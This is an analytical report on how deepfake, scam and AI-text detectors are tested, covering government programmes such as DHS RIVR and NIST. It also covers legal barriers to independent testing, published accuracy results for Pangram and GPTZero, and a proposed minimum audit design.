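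Consumer organisations avoid most of these conflicts. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, buys the products it tests at retail prices and takes no advertising from their makers. In 2025 it examined six voice-cloning services and found that most lacked meaningful safeguards against copying someone's voice without permission. Those services create the danger, but the same method would suit the apps that promise protection, which are cheap and which the organisation's readers already use.

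### Government programmes in Britain and the United States

Governments can pay for large tests and obtain samples that nobody else has, including real criminal material. So far, they have done this testing mostly for police, forensic examiners and businesses.

The British programme grew out of a competition. *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024), from Accelerated Capability Environment, a unit of Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, reports on a July 2024 event in London where government, industry and academic teams presented their work to more than 200 people from across government. A second challenge, which Microsoft hosted and the government funded, followed in early 2026. *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on*, from the trade news site Biometric Update, describes sixteen teams working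 through five live scenarios over four days. Each scenario had its own dataset, which the organisers released at different times to see how the teams and their tools adapted. Teams had to distinguish real, fake and partly manipulated recordings in situations such as identifying victims or protecting an election.

The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, published on 5 February 2026, announced a "deepfake detection evaluation framework" with consistent standards for all types of detection tool. The government intends to test leading products against sexual abuse material, fraud and impersonation, then use the framework to set expectations for industry. Two weeks later, the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* named the Alan Turing Institute and several departments as partners and promised that the results would set new standards "once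 complete", but gave no date. The Register's *UK's 'world-first' deepfake detection framework unlikely to stop the fakes, says expert* reports that the Home Office did not reply when the news site asked for a time frame and details of the technology.

The framework has no published results, so it cannot yet help buyers. It is also unclear whether the government will name products, and whether "all types" of tool includes phone apps. Microsoft sells its own AI products, which does not disqualify it from hosting an event, but the Home Office should say who chooses the samples for the framework itself. The underlying technology may not be ready for firm standards. DSIT's *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a market study that the British technology ministry commissioned from the company PUBLIC, describes it as still in its early stages.

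The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is building harder test material for deepfake detectors because, by its account, they lose 45% to 50% of their performance between academic tests and real use. For its Deepfakes 2026 project, described in NIST's *GenAI*, the agency starts with AI-made faces that belong to no real person. It then makes adversarial versions of some pictures, altered to mislead a detector but still look realistic to people. It also swaps faces and bodies or changes the setting, and uses face-verification systems to check that the results resemble the tricks real forgers use.

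Adversarial pictures make a benchmark harder but not adaptive, because every detector gets the same fixed set, and some will fail on pictures that others handle easily. A good score is therefore stronger evidence than a good score on easy fakes, but it doesn't show how well a detector would handle pictures designed to fool it in particular. NIST offers the benchmark to the research community, so a consumer would benefit only if an app's maker took part and published its score.

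In a related NIST project, the people who use detectors would do some of the testing. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, updated in August 2026, sets out plans for guidelines and a "Deepfake Challenge Kit" for forensic examiners, the specialists who analyse evidence for courts. The kit contains sample media, scoring software and a technical guide. Examiners practise on it before building test sets from the kind of evidence their own agency handles. NIST wants those sets to include fakes from generators newer than those used to train the detector, and "dirty" material such as low-quality surveillance footage and video compressed by social media sites.

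The main measure in the kit is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 50% is guessing, and 100% is perfect ranking. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUC can still have a bad threshold, as the one for Kazakh text did. An examiner can choose a threshold to suit the case, but someone using a phone app usually gets the one its maker chose, so a consumer test would also need the error rates at that setting.

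Public money also supports research that can be mistaken for product testing. In *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced an agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, to continue its work on detecting AI-generated media. The partnership may produce better detectors, but it gives buyers no assessment of those already on sale.

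### Homeland Security's Rally

The most detailed government results come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security runs at a test facility in Maryland. The Rally tests systems that banks and government offices buy to confirm that people applying online are who they claim to be. Applicants have no say in which system is used, and none of the systems is an app that someone could use to check a suspicious video call. The Rally matters to consumers indirectly, because a failed check lets a thief open an account in their name. It is also well designed, which makes it useful to anyone planning a consumer test.

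Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* describes RIVR's three parts. The first compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, the second checked whether the document was authentic, and the third checked whether the person in front of the camera was who they appeared to be. Homeland Security set two standards for each measure, a "threshold" for adequate performance and a stricter "goal".

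Selfie matching had the best results. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers tried systems from 16 vendors on ordinary phones. Ten of the 16 met every threshold and five met the goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A couple of vendors' systems also failed to extract the photograph from the document more often for some demographic groups than for others.

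Only one of seven document-checking systems met the security goal for fraudulent documents, and only two met even the looser threshold, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Four failed the threshold for genuine documents. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents (false positives) and accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones (false negatives), so it accepted fraudulent documents at a higher rate than genuine ones.

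The two best-known results show how hard it is to tell which system is better. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fraudulent documents and rejected 3.15% of genuine ones, while Incode's accepted 13.79% and rejected 0.6%. If 1,000 people applied for an account and 20 of them used forged documents, Incode's system would let through about three forgeries and turn away about six honest applicants. Microblink's would turn away about 31 honest applicants but let through about one forgery for every five or six such groups. A bank would probably prefer Microblink's system, but a service where a forged identity does little damage might prefer Incode's.

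It is not entirely clear which documents were tested. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, tested between July 2025 and January 2026, whereas Biometric Update names only Maryland and California, along with fraudulent documents from a Homeland Security laboratory. The number of states matters because, in the Rally's predecessor, document checkers' performance varied with the state that issued the document and the phone that photographed it, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Twelve systems took part in that earlier round, but Homeland Security never released the detailed document results.

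The third part tested liveness detection, which is meant to distinguish a live person from a mask, photograph or screen. Six of the systems were active, meaning the user has to do something such as turn their head, and 12 were passive. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met at least the threshold for accepting genuine users, but only one met the threshold for stopping attacks. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems did well enough against attacks.

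### Anonymous results, named winners

Homeland Security published the Rally's results under code names, such as "PAD-P 9" for Paravision's liveness system. Anonymity probably helps recruit vendors, since a company risks little by entering and still learns what to fix if it does badly. But each company knows its own code and may reveal it. Incode did so after the selfie-matching results, explaining that the government had withheld the names and that its system was one of the five that met the goals.

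In the liveness tests, three of the 18 entrants, Identy, Paravision and Idemia, publicly identified themselves, and all three had met the benchmark for stopping attacks, which is the main job of these systems. Only one of the other 15 had. A buyer who reads only the companies' announcements would think that liveness detection works, but 14 of the 18 entrants missed that benchmark.

Without a list of entrants, buyers can't tell a company that failed from one that never took part. Companies that do come forward can also choose which results to talk about. Incode describes itself as among the top performers on documents. Its false positive rate there was the lowest of the seven, but its system accepted about one fraudulent document in seven. Identy's founder celebrated "zero attack acceptance", speed and user satisfaction, but the company's system wrongly rejected 6% of genuine users, which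 missed the 5% threshold.

These companies made their claims without inventing results. Microblink calls its 0.88% "near perfect fraud detection" and publishes its less impressive rate for genuine documents alongside it. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* narrows five successful selfie matchers to one by adding a goal for impostors demographically similar to the victim, a sensible measure because a thief may well pick a victim who looks like them. Paravision also discloses that one of its worst-case figures, below 0.35%, came from a single error in 298 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate for that combination of phone and document could be as high as 1.6%.

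Homeland Security plans to change how it runs the Rally. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the next round explicitly targets both threats. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the department also plans tougher datasets, recurring tests and, for the third edition, results that name vendors. Naming vendors may deter the weak ones, and the published average would then overstate how well the market performs. It would still be an improvement, because buyers could ask an absent company why it stayed away.

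### What keeps outsiders from testing

A vendor's contract may forbid testing its product or publishing the results. Database companies have used clauses against publishing benchmark results since the 1980s. Network Associates, which sold consumer security software and later renamed itself McAfee, also forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the clause.

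In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. A teacher who tests a detector on old essays and posts the results therefore has good protection. A laboratory that negotiates a contract for bulk access has less, because the Act covers only individuals and terms they had no real chance to negotiate. The Act also does not require a vendor to keep a critic's account open.

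Researchers worry more about being prosecuted under computer-crime law than about having an account closed. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access to a computer without authorisation, and researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms might count. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Because that policy concerns people looking for security flaws, it probably covers someone who defeats a deepfake detector to show that it can be done, but it less clearly covers someone who counts false accusations against students. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

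Companies could give up some of these powers in advance. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked the major AI developers to promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. The proposal was meant for chatbots and image generators, but a detector company could make the same promise. The part about accounts may matter more in practice, because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study can't finish it, even if a court would have ruled that the testing was legal.

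Vendors have some good reasons to limit testing. With unlimited queries, someone trying to evade detection could keep revising a text until it passes, and a rival could use bulk verdicts to train a competing product. Bad tests, such as those that omit the tool's version number, can also hurt vendors. These reasons support limiting how many queries a stranger may send, or delaying publication of the details of a successful attack, but not keeping error rates secret. Knowing that a tool misses 30% of scams helps a scammer very little.

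Price and manual entry also make independent testing harder. Free versions often restrict the number or length of submissions, and KSL found that full access to McAfee's and Trend Micro's tools typically required a subscription. A newsroom can afford one subscription, but supporting a claim of a very low false positive rate takes thousands of genuine items, which testers would have to paste into a phone app one at a time. Vendors could solve this by offering testers a bulk version and stating in writing that it uses the same model and threshold as the app.

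Updates can undermine a test even when the vendor cooperates. Artifact Security lets products update before each scenario, as they would on a customer's phone, and promises to record the version at the start and end of the test. A product's score may therefore combine results from several versions. *Artifact Security Scam and Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026), an entry on the website of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, gives 22 July 2026 as the report's publication date. Testing was due to end on 27 February, so if the laboratory kept to that timetable, the results were nearly five months old when published.

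Online detectors are even harder to test, because the maker can change the model on its server without the user installing anything. Under NIST's planned guidelines, forensic examiners would retest a tool after every software update, but they can do this only if they know about the update. A vendor could help outsiders check its claims by publishing a dated log of changes and keeping each retired version available to testers for a few months.

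## Testing detectors of AI-written text

Text detectors are the easiest of these tools to test from outside, since a tester needs only an account, some old writing and a chatbot, but published results differ enormously. Pangram and GPTZero have each processed hundreds of human texts without a false positive, while a free detector flagged 81% of human passages in Kazakh. Pangram caught nearly all rewritten AI text in a 2025 test and almost none in a 2026 test. Most of these differences come from the testers' choice of texts.

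### Getting texts of known origin

Human writing from before ChatGPT is useful only if the tester can prove its age. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* used a copy of the Kazakh Wikipedia from 1 May 2022 and web pages that a public archive had captured before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. An archived copy is better evidence than the date shown on a page, because the owner may have rewritten the text since that date.

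Test sets of human writing are safer if they stop well before ChatGPT's release. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, the last batch of supposedly AI-free applications was due on 1 December 2022, one day after the release. Counting "mixed" verdicts, Pangram and GPTZero both flagged a larger share of that year's essays than of the 2021 ones. The researchers treat all of these flags as false positives, but programs built on older language models were already on sale, so a few applicants may have used one. Essays from 2021 or earlier are less likely to have this problem.

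Old text can still be unsuitable for testing detectors. The Kazakh study's author, a native speaker, read a random sample of 52 human passages from the finished collection and found only 33 sound. Twelve were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation, which a detector could reasonably flag. Bad passages don't explain the false positives, though, because one detector also flagged 28 of the 33 sound ones.

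The AI text that testers generate should resemble the human text in everything except authorship. Jabarian and Imas had each model write on the same topic as a human passage and at about the same length. In the Kazakh study, the machine-written passages had a median length of 153 words, against 175 for the human ones, which is probably part of why detectors trained on them flagged so many short human texts. A simple formula that used only surface features, such as punctuation and the spread of sentence lengths, ranked human and machine passages almost as well as the best neural network. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on real submissions.

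Testers should also read what the models produce. In one of the short AI samples that Jabarian and Imas print, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write the text, and any decent detector should easily identify such a refusal as AI-written.

Recent writing is a poor source of human text because so much of it involves AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. If a tester collected 1,000 such pages and labelled them all human, a perfect detector would flag about 240 of them and appear to have a false positive rate of 24%. The estimate is still about 12% for the most widely linked sites, so sampling only well-known sites would not solve the problem.

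Testers can't use a second detector to establish which recent texts are human. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI, GPTZero labelled 108 human, and nobody knows which detector was right about them. Testers who need recent writing, perhaps because a course has changed, should have people write it in an editor that logs every keystroke or edit, as Dycke and colleagues did.

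### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and RoBERTa, a free detector trained on the output of a 2019 language model. They used 1,992 passages written by people, half from novels and the rest from news articles, blogs, reviews and résumés. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%.

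The same threshold means something different in each product, so these figures don't give a fair comparison. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a policy cap, a fixed limit on the false positive rate. A school first decides what share of human-written texts it can accept being wrongly flagged, say 0.5%. The tester then sets each detector to the lowest threshold that stays within this cap and compares their false negative rates, the shares of AI-written texts they miss. The school must also check that it can accept that miss rate, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the university's business school.

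The ranges below cover the four AI models.

| Detector | AI text missed with a 0.5% cap | AI text missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8% to 23.0% | 0.4% to 13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | More than 99% | More than 99% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap on false positives without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. GPTZero missed 100% of the AI text under the cap because it had wrongly flagged about 14 human passages at lower thresholds. Its false positive rate was the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages must have had scores close to the maximum. Avoiding these errors required a threshold so high that GPTZero classified nothing as AI. The cap allowed nine false positives, so if GPTZero had wrongly flagged five fewer human passages, it would have met the cap while missing less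 than 3% of the AI text.

Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages that they then scored, which makes every detector look better than it would on new passages. They also tried capping the false positive rate at 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to test that, because a single error is already 0.05%. The Kazakh study set its thresholds on separate human passages, as a school would have to. It had only 391 of them, so a threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 1% could give anything from 0.4% to 2.6%. A school that wants to choose its own threshold therefore needs one large collection of old essays to set it and another to check it.

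In *GPTZero Tops Accuracy on Chicago Booth Benchmark in 2026*, GPTZero disputes its result, saying that Jabarian and Imas should have used its verdict on the whole document instead of averaging its scores for individual sentences. The company ran the same texts through a version from December 2025 and reports one false positive among the 1,992 human passages and 52 misses among 7,968 AI passages, compared with one false positive and 85 misses for Pangram. On these figures, GPTZero would easily meet the 0.5% cap.

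The objection is reasonable, because visitors to GPTZero's website see the document verdict first. But the company changed both the output and the version in its rerun, so it's unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement. GPTZero also has a stake in the result and ran the test after the paper had come out, though it says it did not explicitly train on these texts. An outside tester could settle the question at little expense by scoring new texts with the document verdict.

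### What "mixed" verdicts do to honest applicants

University admissions essays are more like the writing schools check than novels are. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, with five essays of 250 to 500 words each. The 2021 cycle closed a year before ChatGPT came out, so nearly every essay from that cycle that a detector flagged as AI-written was flagged in error.

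| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged in 2021 | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPTZero: "AI" with any confidence | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.6% | 7.2% |

Only two of the rules the researchers tried wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average: "AI" with high confidence for GPTZero, and "AI" alone for Pangram. They used those two in their main analysis. A university that treats "mixed" as grounds for an inquiry should expect to investigate many people who did nothing wrong.

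Detectors also wrongly flag human writing more often when the text is very short. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram flagged 2.5% of human restaurant reviews and GPTZero flagged 3.3%. They also report that, on news passages of that length written by one model, Pangram missed 22% and GPTZero missed 44%. All the rates in that category are multiples of one ninth, so they seem to rest on nine passages per model, which is far too few to conclude anything.

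### Text that AI has polished

Karr and colleagues took 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology papers and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each: a polished abstract, an abstract polished with access to the full paper, and a new abstract written from the paper alone. They then scored all the abstracts, original and new, with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5.

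| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013 to 2015 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts, polished by Gemini | 64% | 38% |
| Abstracts from 2023 to 2025, polished by Gemini | 80% | 49% |
| New abstracts that Gemini wrote from the papers | 97% | 84% to 85% |

Karr and colleagues use the polished abstracts to represent help that guidelines permit, and conclude that detectors punish honest editing. This conclusion is too strong, because they asked Gemini for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, and did not limit it to grammar. Many teachers would object to a student who did this. The experiment does show that when people ask a chatbot to improve their own writing, Pangram will flag the result more often than not. It does not show how often Pangram flags writing in which a chatbot has corrected only the punctuation.

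Users can't fix the problem by changing the threshold either. On the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 80.1% of polished texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 79.8% at 0.6.

The team also found that the share of recent, unaltered abstracts flagged as AI-written varied widely by subject. Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology, and Karr and colleagues warn that a single policy for all disciplines could be unfair. However, Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which makes a false positive rate above about 4% unlikely. Unless theologians' style has changed a great deal since then, the 27% rate probably reflects mostly real use of AI.

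*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) ranks the two products in the opposite order. It tested them on peer reviews, the reports in which scholars assess each other's papers. Pangram labelled 74.7% of human-written, AI-polished reviews as human, and GPTZero labelled 10.5% of them as human. In the test by Karr and colleagues, Pangram was more likely than GPTZero to flag polished abstracts. The two studies used different prompts and kinds of text, and the peer-review figures count "mixed" as a flag, while Karr and colleagues applied a threshold to a score. A buyer who wants a detector that doesn't flag polished text can't choose one from either study, and will have to test with the kind of polishing that the school allows.

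### Rewriting tools

The two studies that tested commercial rewriting tools, or humanizers, got very different results for Pangram. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through StealthGPT. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewrites in any genre, Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. Karr and colleagues used Undetectable AI a year later, and Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the rewrites.

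Pangram had released new versions of its detector in between. Most likely, Undetectable AI was better than StealthGPT at evading the detector, or Pangram had trained on text from StealthGPT but not from Undetectable AI. Either way, an audit result for one rewriting tool may not hold for another, or for the same tool after an update.

The rewrites also have to be usable. Jabarian and Imas print several by StealthGPT. One adds a recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic" that was not in the original text, and another contains sentences that make no sense. A student who hands in such an essay may get past the detector and still fail the course. Karr and colleagues did not check whether Undetectable AI had preserved the scientific meaning of the abstracts, so the share of rewrites that were usable and got past the detectors could be lower than 96%, though it would have to be far lower for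 the detectors to have performed well.

### Languages other than English

An institution in Kazakhstan that wants a detector today has few options. Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Copyleaks do not list Kazakh as a supported language, and Turnitin returns no report for languages it does not support. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* therefore tested five free detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 passages written by humans. Four of the detectors each flagged between 12% and 81% of the passages as AI-written. On published student essays and reports, one of the five, Desklib, flagged 80%.

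The fifth detector, HC3, flagged no passages at all, human or machine-written, so its false positive rate of zero was no evidence that it could tell them apart. When thresholds were set to cap false positives at 1% on Kazakh text, none of the five detectors caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written text, which is about what flagging 1% of texts at random would catch.

Training on Kazakh helped a great deal. The author's own detector flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85% of text from AI models whose output it had trained on, but only 61% of text from two models built in Kazakhstan for Kazakh. The author had seen test results while choosing the final design, so the detector will probably do somewhat worse on new text. Short passages remained difficult for most of the trained versions. At the default threshold, one version wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length passages and 24.4% of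 the same passages cut to 50 words.

Commercial detectors do better in Arabic, though still far worse than in English. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) used human articles from 2020 or earlier. Originality.ai caught all the AI text but also flagged 8% of the human articles as AI-written. ZeroGPT flagged 38%, Isgen 57% and Smodin 80%. The team tested the commercial tools on only 100 human articles because they had to paste each text in by hand. With so few articles, Originality.ai's true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 15%, and even 3.5% would be bad.

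In the study, the team asked ten AI models to polish the human articles by 10%. Originality.ai classified 92% of the original articles as human. That figure fell to 12% after polishing by Mistral or Gemma-3, but only to 90% after polishing by Claude Sonnet 4.

Much of this gap comes from how well the models followed the instruction. Almohaimeed and colleagues measured how many words the original and polished versions shared. By that measure, Claude replaced roughly 6% of the distinct words, Mistral 21% and Gemma-3 nearly 40%, so "slightly polished" is a poor description of what Gemma-3 did. The amount of editing doesn't explain the whole gap, because Llama-3 changed more words than GPT-4o, yet Originality.ai flagged Llama-3's versions much less often. The data may also contain a mistake, since the Originality.ai results at the 10% and 25% settings are identical for all ten models, which is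 very unlikely to happen by chance.

### Second-language writers and other groups

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors then widely used. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as AI-generated, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The study is included as a chapter in Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

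Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word, explained the false flags. Many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable. Liang's team tested this explanation by having ChatGPT replace words in the essays. The detectors ​falsely flagged fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more American essays after it simplified theirs.

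The TOEFL students and the eighth-graders also differed in age and wrote about different topics, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing two versions of each of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, the author's own and one edited by a native speaker. On the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%.

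Park and colleagues found that editing manuscripts by non-native English speakers did not consistently reduce false positives. The false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for a detector called MAGE, rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, and changed little for several others. If detectors simply penalised non-native English, editing should have lowered the rate more consistently, so "biased against non-native writers" is too broad a description of detectors. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it could not measure the gap between the two groups, and it tested none of the leading commercial products. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

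The evidence on commercial detectors is more reassuring, but there isn't much of it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores, but it gives no figures for these groups. If a detector wrongly flags one essay in a thousand, 1,000 essays from each group would produce about one false flag per group, and a doubled rate in one group could go unnoticed. The Kazakh study cites two conflicting papers from 2026, one that found detectors penalise non-native English and a Czech one that found no systematic bias.

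Autistic writers, like second-language writers, have reason to worry. Some have reported false accusations and suspect that their style is to blame. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through an old OpenAI detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general ones. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, to remove the effect of length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

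The difference is statistically significant but small, and autism may not be the cause. The researchers could not confirm who was autistic, the forums covered different subjects, and some of the posts date from after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI also built the detector for the output of a 2019 model, so the result can't be applied to Pangram or GPTZero. It justifies repeating the test on those detectors with consenting writers whose diagnosis the researchers know.

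### How one detector can be 99% and 51% accurate

Strong and weak results for the same detector can both be right, as data from Karr and colleagues show. The table uses one version of Pangram, one threshold and the same 306 papers from 2013 to 2015. Only the choice of test texts changes, and each row assumes equal numbers of human and AI texts.

| Texts that count as human | Texts that count as AI | Accuracy |
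|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | Abstracts that Gemini wrote from the papers | 98.7% |
| Abstracts that Gemini polished | Abstracts that Gemini wrote from the papers | 66.5% |
| Original abstracts | All of Gemini's versions, after Undetectable AI had rewritten them | About 51% |

Random guessing would get 50%. A vendor would naturally quote the top row and a critic the bottom row, without either misreporting the results. Changing the AI model can make as large a difference, as Nakajima and Mizuno found with GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer.

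Several independent tests found that Pangram and GPTZero are unlikely to label an English essay of ordinary length "AI" if a person wrote it without AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), for example, reports no errors by either product on 200 human texts from before 2022. Those texts came from a public benchmark that the makers may have trained on, and a sample of 200 can only rule out error rates above about 1.5%. But error rates were also low on the admissions essays, which came from a university's private files.

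A verdict of "human" is much weaker evidence than a verdict of "AI". The person may have written the text, or they may have used a rewriting tool or an AI model that the detector handles badly. Detectors are therefore better at catching people who don't try to hide their use of AI than those who do.

### The least an auditor should ask for

The 1,800 essays in the imaginary audit of Marlow 2.1 were all either unaided writing or unaltered chatbot output. That is enough to support a narrow claim, but schools will also encounter all the other cases. The set below is a reasonable minimum for testing a detector sold to schools for use in one language.

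| Texts | Minimum number | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays from 2021 or earlier, of the kind named in the claim | 1,300, one per author | False positives under each label. Up to two errors would support a rate below 0.5% |
| Human essays by second-language writers, on the same tasks and from the same years | 600, one per author | The same, as a separate figure. No errors would support a rate below 0.5% |
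| Human texts close to the detector's minimum length | 300, one per author | The same, as a separate figure |
| Essays by current AI models, from ordinary student prompts | 600, from at least four models | Misses for each model |
| Human essays that AI has polished | 400: 200 originals, each with a request to fix grammar only and a request to improve the prose | The share under each label, and how many words changed |
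| AI essays after a commercial rewriting tool | 300, from at least three tools | Misses for each tool, counting only rewrites that a teacher would accept as coherent |

The auditor should fix every definition, including which of the detector's outputs to read, before scoring anything, as Marlow's testers did. If customers can change the detection threshold, the auditor needs about 1,000 additional human-written essays to set it. Testing a claim about another language requires a complete set of essays in that language. At least one of the rewriting tools should have been updated since the detector's release. Otherwise, the maker may already have trained the detector on their output.

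Scoring the set's 3,500 texts would cost about $80 with Pangram and $200 with GPTZero, at the average fees that Jabarian and Imas recorded in 2025. Finding the old essays is harder. Public archives have plenty, but vendors can train on them, so essays from a school's own files are better. The school must check privacy law before it uploads students' work to a company, and may need permission from people who left years ago. Uploading the essays also gives the vendor copies, so a later audit should include some essays that the vendor has never received.

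## Testing deepfake and scam detectors

Deepfake detectors rarely get the file that the forger made, a problem text detectors mostly avoid because copying text doesn't change the words. By the time someone checks a video, a social network may have compressed it, and other people may have trimmed it or filmed it off a screen. Each step can remove fine detail that detectors rely on, and many laboratory tests include none of these steps.

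*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people shared on social media or sent to a detection platform in 2024. Compared with older benchmarks, the AUC of open-source detectors (how well they rank fakes above genuine items) fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A detector whose AUC falls from near 100% to half that is doing little better than guessing. NIST estimates the same loss between academic tests and real use. Commercial detectors did better, though worse than forensic analysts, and none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

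Those detectors and fakes are now old, but the cause of the drop remains. Many detectors learn the quirks of one dataset instead of general signs of manipulation, as the review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) explains. If every genuine clip in a collection came from YouTube and every fake came straight from the generator, a detector could score very well by recognising YouTube's compression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) checks benchmarks for such shortcuts by fitting a very simple classifier to the output of a general-purpose AI model that wasn't trained to find fakes. If that combination scores well, a good score on the benchmark doesn't prove forensic skill. Auditors can run the same check on their own test sets, and should always process genuine and fake files identically.

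### Changing one condition at a time

An auditor who tests only trimmed, compressed and re-filmed clips may find that a detector fails but not learn why. It's better to start with clean originals and make one changed copy of each clip for each condition.

| Condition | What the auditor changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Sends the clip through a messaging app and downloads it again | Content and length |
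| Re-recording | Plays the clip on a screen and films it with a phone | Content and length |
| Short clips | Cuts the clip to 20, 10 and 5 seconds | File quality |
| New generator | Makes the fake again with a tool released after the detector's last update | Person, script and file format |
| Partial edit | Alters the whole picture, then only the face, then one small object | The original photograph |
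| Coverage | Makes four versions, pairing a genuine or fake voice with a genuine or fake picture | Person and script |

Testing a tool on the four versions in the last row shows what it examines. A tool that analyzes only audio should flag both clips with a fake voice and miss the clip with a fake face and a genuine voice. A tool that analyzes only faces may not accept a fake of a burning building for analysis.

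An auditor who uses the same clips throughout can compare the verdicts clip by clip. Suppose a detector catches 270 of 300 fakes in their original form and 240 after compression, with 36 going from caught to missed and 6 from missed to caught. If compression made no difference, those 42 changes would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 6 would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. The auditor should make the same comparison for the genuine clips, since compression can also cause false alarms.

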